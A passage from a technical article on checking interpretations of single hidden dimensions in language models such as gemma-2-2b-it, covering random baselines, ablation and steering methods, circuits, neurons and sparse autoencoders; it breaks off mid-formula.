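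The gap is small but probably real. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran an automated test of this type five times on a single autoencoder for Gemma-2-2b. The average score had a standard deviation of 0.004 across runs, so a difference of less than about 0.016 between two single runs doesn't mean much.

The restricted directions are also less random than they sound. A vector can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training could still align the vector with a meaningful direction far more closely than chance would. The encoder, which determines the tokens that activate each feature, was trained without this restriction.

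A second baseline from Korznikov and colleagues is closer to the question of single dimensions. They fixed the encoder at random and trained only the threshold and the decoder, so a random direction determined which tokens activated each feature. Each token activated about 160 of the 73,728 features, so on average a feature was active on about one token in 460. Interpreting such a feature is much like reading the top tokens of a random direction in Gemma-2-2B. About 30% of the features scored above 0.7, which means their descriptions were fairly accurate.

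This result is hard to reconcile with the random autoencoder in the table, where three-quarters of the features scored 0.59 or less on detection. The two studies used different models, scorers and ways of picking examples. Investigators therefore can't use a baseline from another paper and have to measure random directions with the same scorer and texts they use for the dimension they are studying.

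Readings can also be compared with those from a model with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with randomized weights. In many cases, the features got fuzzing scores similar to those from the trained models, especially in the larger models. As a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and scores fell to about chance.

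That control suggests why the random models did so well. Each word keeps the same random vector throughout, so a feature can be active only on "ATP" and have an accurate description. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random models were mostly active on one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

One way to test for learning is to check a description on words it was not based on. If the word vectors are random, "ATP" is no closer to "enzyme" than to "violin", so a description based on one set of biology terms should fail on others. Testing only on new sentences would not reveal this failure, because the same words would come up again.

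### A protocol for dimension 2106

The claim to test is that dimension 2106 responds to biology terms. The investigator should choose the layers, the cutoffs and the controls before looking at any results.

The check requires two collections of texts, such as exam questions in many subjects and encyclopedia articles on many topics, with at least 100,000 tokens in each. Any shared instructions and the first few tokens of every text are removed. The top 1% of values count as high, which gives at least 1,000 tokens per collection, and no word is used more than five times. The description is written from half of the exam questions, and the other half and all the encyclopedia articles are kept for testing.

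Random directions used for comparison should have about the same variance as the dimension being tested, measured along a direction of length 1. Multiplying a direction by a constant doesn't achieve this, because it leaves the order of the tokens unchanged. Dimension 2106 has a variance of 80.48 on biology questions. A random direction across all 2,304 dimensions will usually vary much less, because most of them have small values. One can instead put random weights on the dimensions that vary most, leaving out 2106, and keep only the mixtures with a variance between 60 and 100. Nineteen of these are enough to test one candidate. If 2106 were no different from them, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first.

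**Blind raters.** *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a test that doesn't require a written explanation of the unit. A rater sees five short texts with some tokens marked. Four of the texts activate the unit, and the rater tries to pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the rating themselves and averaged 65% on 56 learned features, and 78% when the examples came from the highest activations. For dimension 2106, raters should judge 50 sets per collection, mixed with sets for the random directions, without knowing which is which. That makes 2,000 sets, so a language model will have to judge most of them. In the paper, Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, which is good enough if people check a sample.

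In a held-out prediction test, a scorer receives the description and 200 tokens from each collection's test texts, shown in context. Half of the tokens should have values in the top 1% and be words that did not appear in the examples used to write the description. The other half should come from the remaining 99% and include technical terms from chemistry and law, because otherwise the descriptions "biology term" and "technical noun" would score equally well. Each random direction should have its own description, written in the same way and scored on the same test.

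| Test in each collection | Counts for the reading | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, 50 sets | More correct than for any of the 19 random directions | 15 or fewer correct |
| Prediction, 200 tokens | 151 or more correct, and more than for any random direction | 113 or fewer correct |

Someone who guesses has about a 3% chance of getting 16 or more sets right, and the same chance of getting 114 or more tokens right. The higher bar is 151 tokens because so many random features scored above 0.7. A description that is right 70% of the time would reach 151 in about 5% of tests, and one that is right 80% of the time would do so in about 95%. Results between the two columns are undecided and need more tokens. The standard error for one unit is about 0.03 here, far more than the 0.004 that Chanin found, because Chanin's figure is for an average over many features.

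If the description works on exam questions but not on encyclopedia articles, it may still be true of exam questions, and the investigator should state that limit. If it predicts well in both collections but some random directions do equally well, dimension 2106 does track biology terms, but its coordinate axis is not special. To test fairly whether an axis is special, an investigator who picked the clearest of twelve dimensions should compare it with the clearest of twelve random directions. Testing all seven dimensions that Roh and colleagues interpret would take 139 random directions to keep the overall risk of a false success at 5%.

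The figures Roh and colleagues report allow a rough guess at the outcome. Their top 100 tokens from 50 questions are close to the top 1%. Biology terms make up 73% of that list for dimension 2106 and perhaps 20% of ordinary tokens in biology questions. A scorer who answered "high" for every biology term would be right on 73 of 100 high tokens and 80 of 100 others, or 153 out of 200, which is just above the bar. For dimension 1046, numbers make up 34% of the list and about the same share of ordinary tokens as biology terms do, so the total would be 114, barely better than guessing. Both estimates are probably too high, because the descriptions were based on the same texts and words.

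## Checking a reading by changing the dimension

A list of top tokens shows when dimension 2106 is high, but not whether any later layer uses it. The value could be a by-product of something else the model computes about "ATP", in which case changing it would not affect the predictions. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, distinguish what a unit encodes from what the model uses. They tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL on both counts.

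Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 in the simulation test. On new sentences, the neurons were active on 64% of the words that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions fit 50% of the words on which the neurons were active. The researchers also tested whether the neurons controlled the model's answers to prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents years, giving it the value it has on a prompt about another year should change the answer to match that other prompt. They found no evidence that the neurons controlled the answers in this way. Changing one neuron may not be enough, because neurons in the same layer often have similar descriptions, but the result shows that a high description score doesn't guarantee a causal role.

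### Zero, the average or another input's value

An investigator who removes a dimension's normal value has to put something in its place. The usual choices are zero, the dimension's average over a set of texts, and its value on another input. If the dimension has mean μ and variance σ², the average squared size of the change is

```
zero:                      μ² + σ²
average:                   σ²
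value on another input:    2σ²      (if the inputs are unrelated)
```

In the average squared change from zeroing a dimension, only the σ² term reflects how the dimension varies with the text. The μ² term comes from moving the dimension away from its usual level. Dimension 2106 ranks seventh by size in biology, which puts its average magnitude there between 11 and 17, and its variance there is 80.48. The μ² term therefore makes up roughly 60% to 78% of the squared change. For dimension 334, with an average near 102 on ordinary tokens and an assumed standard deviation of 15, the share is 98%.

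For this reason, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers the other two choices, which delete the information that varies across a set of texts and keep whatever is constant.

Zeroing a large dimension also makes normalisation enlarge all the other entries, as in the earlier example with entries of size 1. The average magnitudes that Roh and colleagues report at different ranks allow a more realistic estimate: the squares of the other 2,303 entries add up to at least about 7,200 on biology text. The table uses that figure for the word "lipids", where dimension 334 is 148.3, and treats averages across layers as the values at one layer:

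| Value given to dimension 334 | Its value after normalisation | Every other entry, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 148.3 (unchanged) | 41.7 | 1.00 |
| 120.8 (its value on "the") | 39.3 | 1.16 |
| 102 (its average) | 36.9 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.01 |

Zeroing the dimension doubles all the other entries that the next block reads. On a token where the dimension is at 115, the factor is about 1.7. The block also loses a value near 40 that it normally receives on every token. This would lower the input to a neuron that reads dimension 334 with a weight of 0.05 by 2, although the neuron's other weights were learned with that contribution present. Both disruptions would occur even if the dimension were a constant that encoded nothing.

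Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the activations to their averages instead left accuracy at 68.94%, and zeroing the same number of medium-sized activations did no harm. The largest massive activation had an average of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, so nearly all of the mean squared change from zeroing it came from μ², the square of its average.

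The damage from zeroing massive activations varies widely among Gemma-3 models, as it did among Gemma-2 models. When Owen and colleagues zeroed them in Gemma-3-4B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.88 to 172.25. In Gemma-3-12B, it rose only from 5.49 to 5.52.

The average isn't always the gentlest replacement, however. In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing units did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages. This is probably because many units in such networks are at zero when the pattern they respond to is absent. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, therefore tried a unit's most common value. They replaced half of the values inside the attention heads of Mistral 7B and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly:

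| Replacement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.1% |
| Most common value | 51.3% |
| Average | 49.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% |
| Values from random text | 17.9% to 27.0% |

The middle three rows are close because most of these units are centred on zero, unlike dimension 334. The last row is surprising because *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes using values from other inputs as probably the most principled choice, since every such value occurs naturally. But a value that occurs naturally in one text can be out of place in another. Pochinkov and colleagues took their replacement values from random characters, random tokens and generated text, so their result is a reason to swap values only between closely matched prompts.

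Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these replacements on one scale. Take two prompts that differ in one word. Let m be the midpoint of a unit's two values, and Δ the other prompt's value minus this prompt's own. Replacing the unit's value with v is then a "dose" of

```
λ = 2(m − v) / Δ
```

A dose of 1 leaves the prompt unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 swaps in the other prompt's value. If dimension 334 is at 148 with a biology word and 116 with an ordinary one, the midpoint is 132. Zeroing the dimension in the biology prompt is then a dose of −8.25, far beyond a full swap. Zeroing it in the other prompt is a dose of +8.25, which exaggerates the original difference, so an investigator who zeroes the dimension in both prompts is running two opposite experiments.

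Ahmad and colleagues recommend choosing the dose instead, for example 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. In four models, the responses they measured were nearly linear over this range and levelled off beyond −1, so a measurement at −8 is a poor guide to what a dimension does in ordinary use.

### Masking a dimension from another subject's list

Roh and colleagues did include a control for general damage. For each subject, they masked a dimension from the subject's own list, then one of equal rank from the list of a randomly chosen other subject. The losses are in percentage points of accuracy, averaged over subjects:

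| Rank by size | From the subject's own list | From another subject's list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.23 | 1.86 | 3.37 |
| 5 | 3.37 | 1.89 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 3.37 | 1.75 | 1.62 |
| 15 | 1.16 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 1.09 | 0.21 | 0.88 |

They conclude that the damage is specific to the subject. The difference at rank 5 is probably not due to chance, since the standard error is about 0.4 points if the two masked models disagree on 5% of the questions. The first row is less reliable, because another table lists its 5.23-point loss at rank 2. If rank 2 is correct, the row compares a second-ranked dimension with a third-ranked one.

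The lists also overlap too much for this to be a clean control. Biology and mathematics share the same first four dimensions in the same order (334, 1393, 1645 and 1068). For that pair, the other subject's rank-3 dimension is the same dimension, so the two losses must be equal. The difference in the table must come from other pairs of subjects, and may be larger for them than the average suggests.

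A more serious problem is that dimensions with the same rank in different subjects' lists can differ in size on the same text. Dimension 1046 ranks eighth in mathematics but isn't in biology's top ten, so its average magnitude on biology text is at most 10.97, while biology's own eighth dimension is at least that large. Zeroing a dimension from the subject's own list is therefore usually the bigger change, and that alone could produce a gap. Replacing both dimensions with their averages instead would remove much of this difference.

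Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran a similar control on five models, including gemma-2-2b-it. For each of six tasks, they found the parts of the model that mattered most, removed them, and compared the loss with the average loss from removing the parts found for the other tasks. The difference was 29.4 points for individual MLP neurons. For whole attention heads and MLP blocks it was only 0.7 points, although removing them generally did more damage than removing random parts of the same number and type. Doing more damage than a random control therefore shows that a part matters, but not that it matters for one task in particular. Their conclusions held when they removed parts by substituting averages instead of zeros.

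They also removed the same parts in each task and compared the effects. Removing the heads and blocks that only the addition task relied on cut accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the remaining tasks, removing the parts thought to be used only by that task reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much, or more.

Roh and colleagues compare the effects of masking different dimensions on the same subject. A claim about dimension 2106 also needs a comparison across subjects, to test whether masking it hurts performance on biology questions more than on law or history questions. Their masking search covered every dimension in every subject, so they must already have a version of this result, but they don't report it. With 50 questions per subject, the result would be noisy, and it would still rely on zeroing the dimension.

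### Steering selected dimensions

Roh and colleagues also tried to improve the model's answers by steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state while the model runs. They built the vector for each subject from the 50 identification questions:

```
v = (average hidden vector on questions answered correctly)
    − (average hidden vector on questions answered incorrectly)

all dimensions:        new h = h + α · v
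selected dimensions:   new h = h + α · (m ⊙ v)
```

Each layer has its own v, and α sets the strength of the change. The mask m is 1 for the k dimensions with the largest s_j and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If v is (6, −1, 0.5), the mask is (1, 0, 0) and α is 0.5, the model's vector changes by (3, 0, 0).

On MMLU, steering only the selected dimensions of gemma-2-2b-it raised accuracy by 3.09 points on average (about 88 more correct answers out of 2,850), while steering all dimensions raised it by 1.51 points (about 43 more). Steering only the selected dimensions did better in 34 of the 57 subjects and worse in 5, with 18 ties. In high school biology, it raised accuracy by 6 points, or three questions, while steering all dimensions left it unchanged.

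These figures are the best result for each method in each subject. Roh and colleagues tried full steering at ten strengths, from 0.1 to 1. They tried selected steering at the same strengths with each of five values of k, which makes fifty settings. They picked the best setting using the same 50 questions on which they report the gain.

Suppose steering has no real effect and only moves a subject's score at random, with a standard deviation of 2 points (one question). The best of three independent attempts would then average 1.7 points above the baseline, and the best of ten would average 3.1. Neighbouring settings give similar answers, so ten settings might amount to about three independent attempts, and fifty to about ten. So luck could produce averages like those reported, though this rough calculation doesn't show that it did.

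Using the same k for every subject gives a fairer comparison. Selected steering's average gain rises from 1.47 points with 100 dimensions to 2.07 with 500, compared with 1.51 for full steering. So 1.02 points of the original 1.58-point advantage came from choosing k separately for each subject. With 500 dimensions, selected steering is better in 21 subjects and worse in 11. Two equally good methods would split at least this unevenly about 11% of the time.

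Roh and colleagues found the same ordering in four other models. For example, Llama-3.1-8b-it gained 3.48 points from selected steering and 1.56 from full steering. The consistency is encouraging, but extra settings would favour selected steering in every model.

The MMLU experiment doesn't include a comparison between the selected dimensions and the same number of random ones. This matters because v is a noisy estimate from 50 questions, so dropping most of its entries might help regardless of which ones are kept. Even if the selected dimensions clearly did better than random ones, that would tell us little about what dimension 2106 means, because the vector separates right answers from wrong ones, not biology from other subjects, and it changes at least 100 dimensions at once.

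### What would support a claim about meaning

Arora and colleagues, for example, tested a single MLP neuron whose description was the word "is" in phrases about state capitals. They multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on prompts whose correct answer was a capital. In most cases they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas. This result is much more informative than a fall in accuracy, because the answer changed in the way one would expect from the description.

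The corresponding prediction for dimension 2106 is that raising it makes biology-related words more likely and lowering it makes them less likely, while other words barely change. A random direction of equal size should not have this effect. Ambiguous prompts would be useful here, since "The cell was" could continue with biology, a prison or a spreadsheet. The investigator would choose the word lists in advance and compute

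```
S = average change in log-probability of biology words
    − average change in log-probability of equally common other words
```

A shift of 9 is about one standard deviation for dimension 2106. It should be added at one layer, because the stream carries it forward, and adding 9 at each of 26 layers would total 234. The dimension's highest printed value on the biology questions is 48.6, so a shift of 234 would take the model far outside its normal range. S should rise steadily as the shift goes from −9 to 9, and more steeply than it does for shifts of the same length along any of the 19 random directions from the earlier protocol.

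| Result of raising dimension 2106 | What follows |
|---|---|
| Biology words rise, others don't, and random directions do nothing similar | Good evidence for the reading |
| Chemistry and physics words rise as much | The dimension may track technical language in general |
| Predictions get worse on every subject | General damage |
| Random directions favour biology words as much | The axis isn't special |

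One can also test a reading on text the model writes freely. *SAEExplainer* (2026) generates three sets of continuations from neutral openings such as "I think" and "We", one while amplifying the unit being tested and two while amplifying random other units. A language model reads the unit's description and picks the matching set, so guessing is right a third of the time. For dimension 2106, random directions of equal size could replace the other units.

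If changing a dimension that tracks biology had only a small effect, the model might still use that dimension, because other neurons could offset the change. Ahmad and colleagues found two MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9b-it that carried 54% of the model's ability to judge statements true or false. A later neuron normally worked against that judgement, contributing −2.1 to the score. As they weakened and then reversed the signal from the first two neurons, going well past a full swap, the later neuron's contribution rose to +3.9. The output therefore changed less than it would have if the later neuron's contribution had stayed the same.

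*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a swap can also succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose one direction differs between two prompts but has no effect on later layers, while a second direction can change the output but is zero on both prompts. On these two directions, the biology prompt is at (4, 0) and the other prompt is at (−4, 0). A dimension that mixes the directions equally has the values 2.83 and −2.83, so it appears to separate the prompts. Copying the biology value into the other prompt moves that prompt to (0, 4). The output changes because the second direction is now at 4, a value it had on neither prompt.

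This is most likely inside an MLP block, because W_out turns a long list into a shorter one, so changes along many directions don't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues argue that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to it. But a hidden dimension that carries traces of many features could still combine an unused signal about biology with an unrelated influence on the output.

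## Other units to read: MLP neurons, learned features and sparse models

If gemma-2-2b-it represents biology along a direction spread over hundreds of coordinates, dimension 2106 carries only part of that representation. An MLP neuron, or a direction learned by a separate network, might match the concept better. Researchers have also trained models whose hidden dimensions are meant to be readable.

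### Counting the units behind one behaviour

Researchers can compare types of unit without judging descriptions by counting how many units of each type a model needs for a task. Arora and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and should score "have" above "has". Each example has a counterpart with the subject's number switched. They measured how much higher the model scores the correct verb form than the wrong one.

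A circuit is a small set of units that together produce a behaviour. For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each unit contributes to the lead, and kept the units with the highest estimates. They then tested the circuit on 40 other pairs, replacing units with their averages:

```
faithfulness = (lead with only the circuit intact − lead with no unit intact)
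               / (lead of the full model − lead with no unit intact)

completeness = (lead with all units except the circuit intact − lead with no unit intact)
               / (lead of the full model − lead with no unit intact)
```

Suppose the lead is 4.0 in the full model and 0.5 when every unit is set to its average. If the circuit alone gives a lead of 3.3, its faithfulness is 0.8. If the lead is 0.85 when only the circuit's units are set to their averages, its completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

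Circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs at similar scores. This counts directly against hidden dimensions as units to read, because the entries of an MLP block's output lie along the same axes as the residual stream. Circuits for the agreement task used far fewer neurons than output entries, even though each layer has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output entries.

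Residual coordinates also needed considerably larger circuits than neurons did. Arora and colleagues plot this gap but don't quantify it. Some of it may arise because they count a neuron once but count a residual coordinate as a separate unit at every layer. A circuit that relies on a value from layer 10 therefore has to include the same coordinate at layer 11, layer 12 and so on, or the averaging will erase the value. MLP outputs don't have this problem, so the 100-fold difference is the cleaner result.

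The results also depend on how contributions are estimated. Integrated gradients, the usual method, moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the counterpart, and averages the effect on the lead. Under this method, neurons did somewhat worse than the features of a sparse autoencoder. Arora and colleagues then used RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of ten. It treats the attention weights, the normalisation divisor and part of the MLP's nonlinearity as constants at their current values. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the autoencoder features. RelP also improved the results for residual coordinates, but neurons still did better. In Gemma-2-2B, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs and came close to those of learned features.

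A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. The method found 257 neurons for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. In the agreement task, neuron 12056 of layer 19 is negative on plural English subjects such as "they" and positive on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.

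### Why neurons still have several meanings

The nonlinearity encourages features to align with neurons, but a single neuron can still represent several features. Superposition is one cause. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes another that applies even without superposition.

They imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each calls for a different next token. The model can only give one set of predictions when the neuron is on and another when it is off:

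| Neuron is on for | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | Loss on D | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.82 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the first row, the model predicts A with certainty and otherwise splits its probability among three tokens. In the second, it always splits its probability between two. The second has the lower loss, so training favours a neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and individual neurons still responded to several things. In a small model with ordinary activations, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

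Neurons may be better units than their reputation suggests. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate an MLP block using units, called features, that are rarely active. Researchers often use these features in place of neurons, but *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many of them match single neurons in their input weights, output weights and activations.

### Separating a neuron's meanings

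Two methods from 2026 accept that a neuron has several meanings and try to list them. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, start from the texts on which the neuron is most active:

1. A language model writes a broad explanation that keeps every plausible cause of the activity.
2. It breaks the explanation into single conditions, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones. Each group counts as one meaning.
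3. It rewrites the description of each meaning several times, using a score for how well the description predicts the neuron's activations.

The method found 2.2 to 2.5 meanings per neuron in Gemma-2-2B and 4.5 to 5.5 in Llama-3.1-8B. Rewriting raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.10. For example, the average score in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B rose from 0.517 to 0.619.

The number of meanings depends on how finely the algorithm groups the conditions, so the difference between the two models may come from the grouping rather than from their neurons. Liu and colleagues also define each score on the texts that belong to one meaning, which is an easier test than predicting everything a neuron does. Like other methods that start from high activations, this one overlooks the middle of the range. Repeated rewriting also takes more compute than writing a single description, so running the method on every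 neuron in a model would take a lot of compute.

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) analyze a neuron using only its weights, without any text. A neuron's weight vector w has one entry per hidden dimension, so the unembedding matrix can turn it into a score for every word. If a few words have extreme scores, the kurtosis over the vocabulary is high. (The earlier test for special axes used kurtosis over coordinates.) In two models with known single-concept neurons, the median kurtosis of those neurons was higher than that of 90% of the other neurons in the same layers in one model, and 95% in the other.

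Their method, ROTATE, searches for a vector v that is close to w but concentrates on fewer words:

```
loss = −λ · log(1 + kurtosis of v's word scores) + 1 − cosine(v, w)
```

The constant λ sets the balance between the two aims. After finding one vector, ROTATE hides the words with the most extreme scores and searches again, repeating this 50 times for each weight vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the vectors it finds vocabulary channels.

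The test of each channel in gemma-2-2b-it used 40 texts that fit the channel's description and 40 that did not, all written by a language model. The channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the first set. About 46% of channels passed, compared with 33% to 37% of the autoencoder features that best matched the same neurons. The random baseline passed 17% to 24% of the time, so a pass is only weak evidence for any one channel.

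Avrahamy and colleagues also removed a channel from a neuron's input weights. The neuron's activation fell towards zero on the texts assigned to that channel and hardly changed on others. This is partly a result of the method, because they assigned each text to the channel most aligned with its hidden vector, so removing that channel removes much of the neuron's input. Their test on output weights is more convincing. Removing a channel made the words associated with it 87% to 90% less frequent when the model decoded the neuron's output vector, while removing a different channel from the same neuron made them slightly more frequent.

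An investigator could apply the same kurtosis measure to dimension 2106's entries in the unembedding matrix to check whether a few words stand out and whether they come from biology.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives up the model's own units and learns new ones. It takes a hidden vector x, computes an activation f for each of its features, and tries to rebuild x from the active ones. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use this version:

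```
f_i  = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)                 activation of feature i
x̂    = c + Σ_i f_i · d_i                   reconstruction of x
loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · Σ_i f_i · |d_i|      averaged over many tokens
```

The encoder weights e_i and the bias b_i determine when feature i is active. The decoder vector d_i is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction, and c is a fixed offset. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each vector from few features. The TopK version drops the activity penalty and keeps only the k largest activations.

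The penalty helps with superposition by favouring one explanation when several fit the same vector. In the earlier two-dimensional example, mathematics and biology, each at strength 4, together produced the vector (5.66, 0), and so did law alone at strength 5.66. If the decoder has all three directions at length 1, both explanations rebuild the vector perfectly. The penalty is 5.66λ for law and 8λ for mathematics with biology, so the loss favours law. This is usually right if concepts are rare, but wrong whenever a text combines mathematics and biology.

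The best-documented features are far more specific than dimension 2106 appears to be. Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer model and found a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of all tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those with activations above 5. For dimension 2106, the base rate is perhaps 20%, and the share of the top 100 is 73%. The Arabic feature is a favourable example, which the researchers chose partly because a script is easy to recognise automatically.

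Templeton and colleagues studied features in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model from 2024. One feature was active on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When they raised it to three times its usual maximum, the model responded to correct code with an invented error message. That value is far outside the normal range, but the change in output closely fits the description of the feature as a response to bugs in code.

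They also checked whether the features merely duplicated the model's own units. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3. No coordinate of the residual stream correlated strongly with them either. This is evidence against reading meaning from single coordinates, but it isn't conclusive, because a coordinate that tracked a concept only at its extreme values would also have a low correlation with the feature.

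The agreement task allows a direct comparison between features and neurons. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found autoencoder features in Pythia-70M for plural nouns, plural subjects and upcoming plural verbs. Removing the plural features from a subject made the model choose a singular verb, and adding them had the opposite effect. Features for the singular had less effect, which suggests that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. They found similar results in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. These features make agreement easier to interpret than 200 neurons do. But Pythia-70M also marked plural nouns with features that had no effect on the verb, so even a feature with a clear meaning needs a causal test.

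### What learned features cost

The first drawback of learned features is that they require training an autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors to train one for their one-layer model. Many of the features may also be unusable. In an autoencoder with 1 million features trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2% were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. With 34 million features, 65% were dead, so making the autoencoder 32 times larger gave only about 11 times as many working features.

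The second is reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues report that their autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% was missing from the features. An investigator who studies only the features may miss something the model uses. Arora and colleagues allowed for this by counting the leftover error as an extra unit.

Learned features also don't divide concepts in a stable way. In a larger autoencoder, a general feature, such as one for biology, may split into narrower ones, such as one for cells and one for genes. *C2R* (2026) distinguishes this splitting from absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases and leaves "holes" in the general feature.

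*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sets out why training rewards absorption. Suppose that biology and ATP have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that ATP never occurs without biology. On the token "ATP", both are present at strength 1:

| Features active on "ATP" | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and ATP, separately | 0 | 2λ |
| One feature that points along their sum | 0 | 1.41λ |

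The second solution is just as accurate and has a lower penalty, so the biology feature learns not to activate on "ATP". Someone who read its top tokens would call it a biology feature and would not know that it misses one of the most typical biology terms.

Researchers usually measure absorption with the first letters of words, because the right answer is known. In the test described in *Tree SAE* (2026), they fit a linear detector for a letter, select the features that best detect it, and count the cases those features miss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser autoencoders. The test assumes that the linear detector has found the unit the model uses, but it may not have. *C2R* proposes an extra training penalty to prevent both splitting and absorption.

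Description scores for learned features also need a baseline, since autoencoders with partly random weights can score nearly as well.

### Models trained to be sparse

Another option is to train the model differently so that the hidden dimensions themselves become readable. *TopK Language Models* keeps only the 64 largest entries of the hidden vector in every layer except the last two, and phases in this restriction over the first 20% of training. Keeping only the largest entries makes the axes special by design, because rotating them would change which entries are kept.

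Dimension 894 responds to "work" in nearly every layer, though early in training it did so only in the lower layers. Averaging over layers assumes this kind of stable role, which is hard to establish in an ordinary model. Adding a constant to a single dimension also changed the text the model wrote. The printed continuation for the "work" dimension is about a power plant and its engines, and the one for the numbers dimension is a string of number words. The dimensions clearly affect the output, but one sample each isn't enough to tell how specific the effect is.

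The performance cost is much larger than the paper's claim that sparsity "does not materially degrade language-model performance". These are its results for models with 24 layers:

| Test | Ordinary, 1,024 dimensions | Ordinary, 2,048 dimensions | TopK, 2,048 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out web text (lower is better) | 11.76 | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 15.99 | 11.73 | 21.98 |
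| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 31.6% | 38.8% | 35.1% |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 56.3% | 64.1% | 32.6% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 32.1% | 37.5% | 27.9% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 21.8% | 25.4% | 27.8% |

On held-out web text, the TopK model performs about as well as an ordinary model with half as many dimensions. On ARC-Easy, it scores close to the 25% expected from guessing, while even the smallest ordinary model in the study, with 8 layers and 1,024 dimensions, scores 50.0%. The TopK model does better than the ordinary models on OpenBookQA, but all three scores are close to chance.

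The dimensions may not have single meanings either, because Bricken and colleagues still found neurons with mixed meanings when only one neuron could be active. The evidence for single meanings is a handful of named dimensions and lower semantic entropy, but semantic entropy can be low even for unrelated tokens.

Researchers can also make the weights sparse instead of the activations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains models in which the vast majority of weights are zero, so each unit has few connections. Their circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights, which was not possible in ordinary models. Like TopK models, these are new models, so an investigator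 can't use their circuits to learn what dimension 1046 does in gemma-2-2b-it.

### Writing text for any direction

All the methods so far search existing text or inspect weights. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, instead train a language model to write text that activates a given direction. Their writer is a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B. It receives a direction v, which they add to its hidden state at a placeholder token, and its text x earns the score

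```
s(v, x) = highest cosine similarity between v and h_t(x), over tokens t

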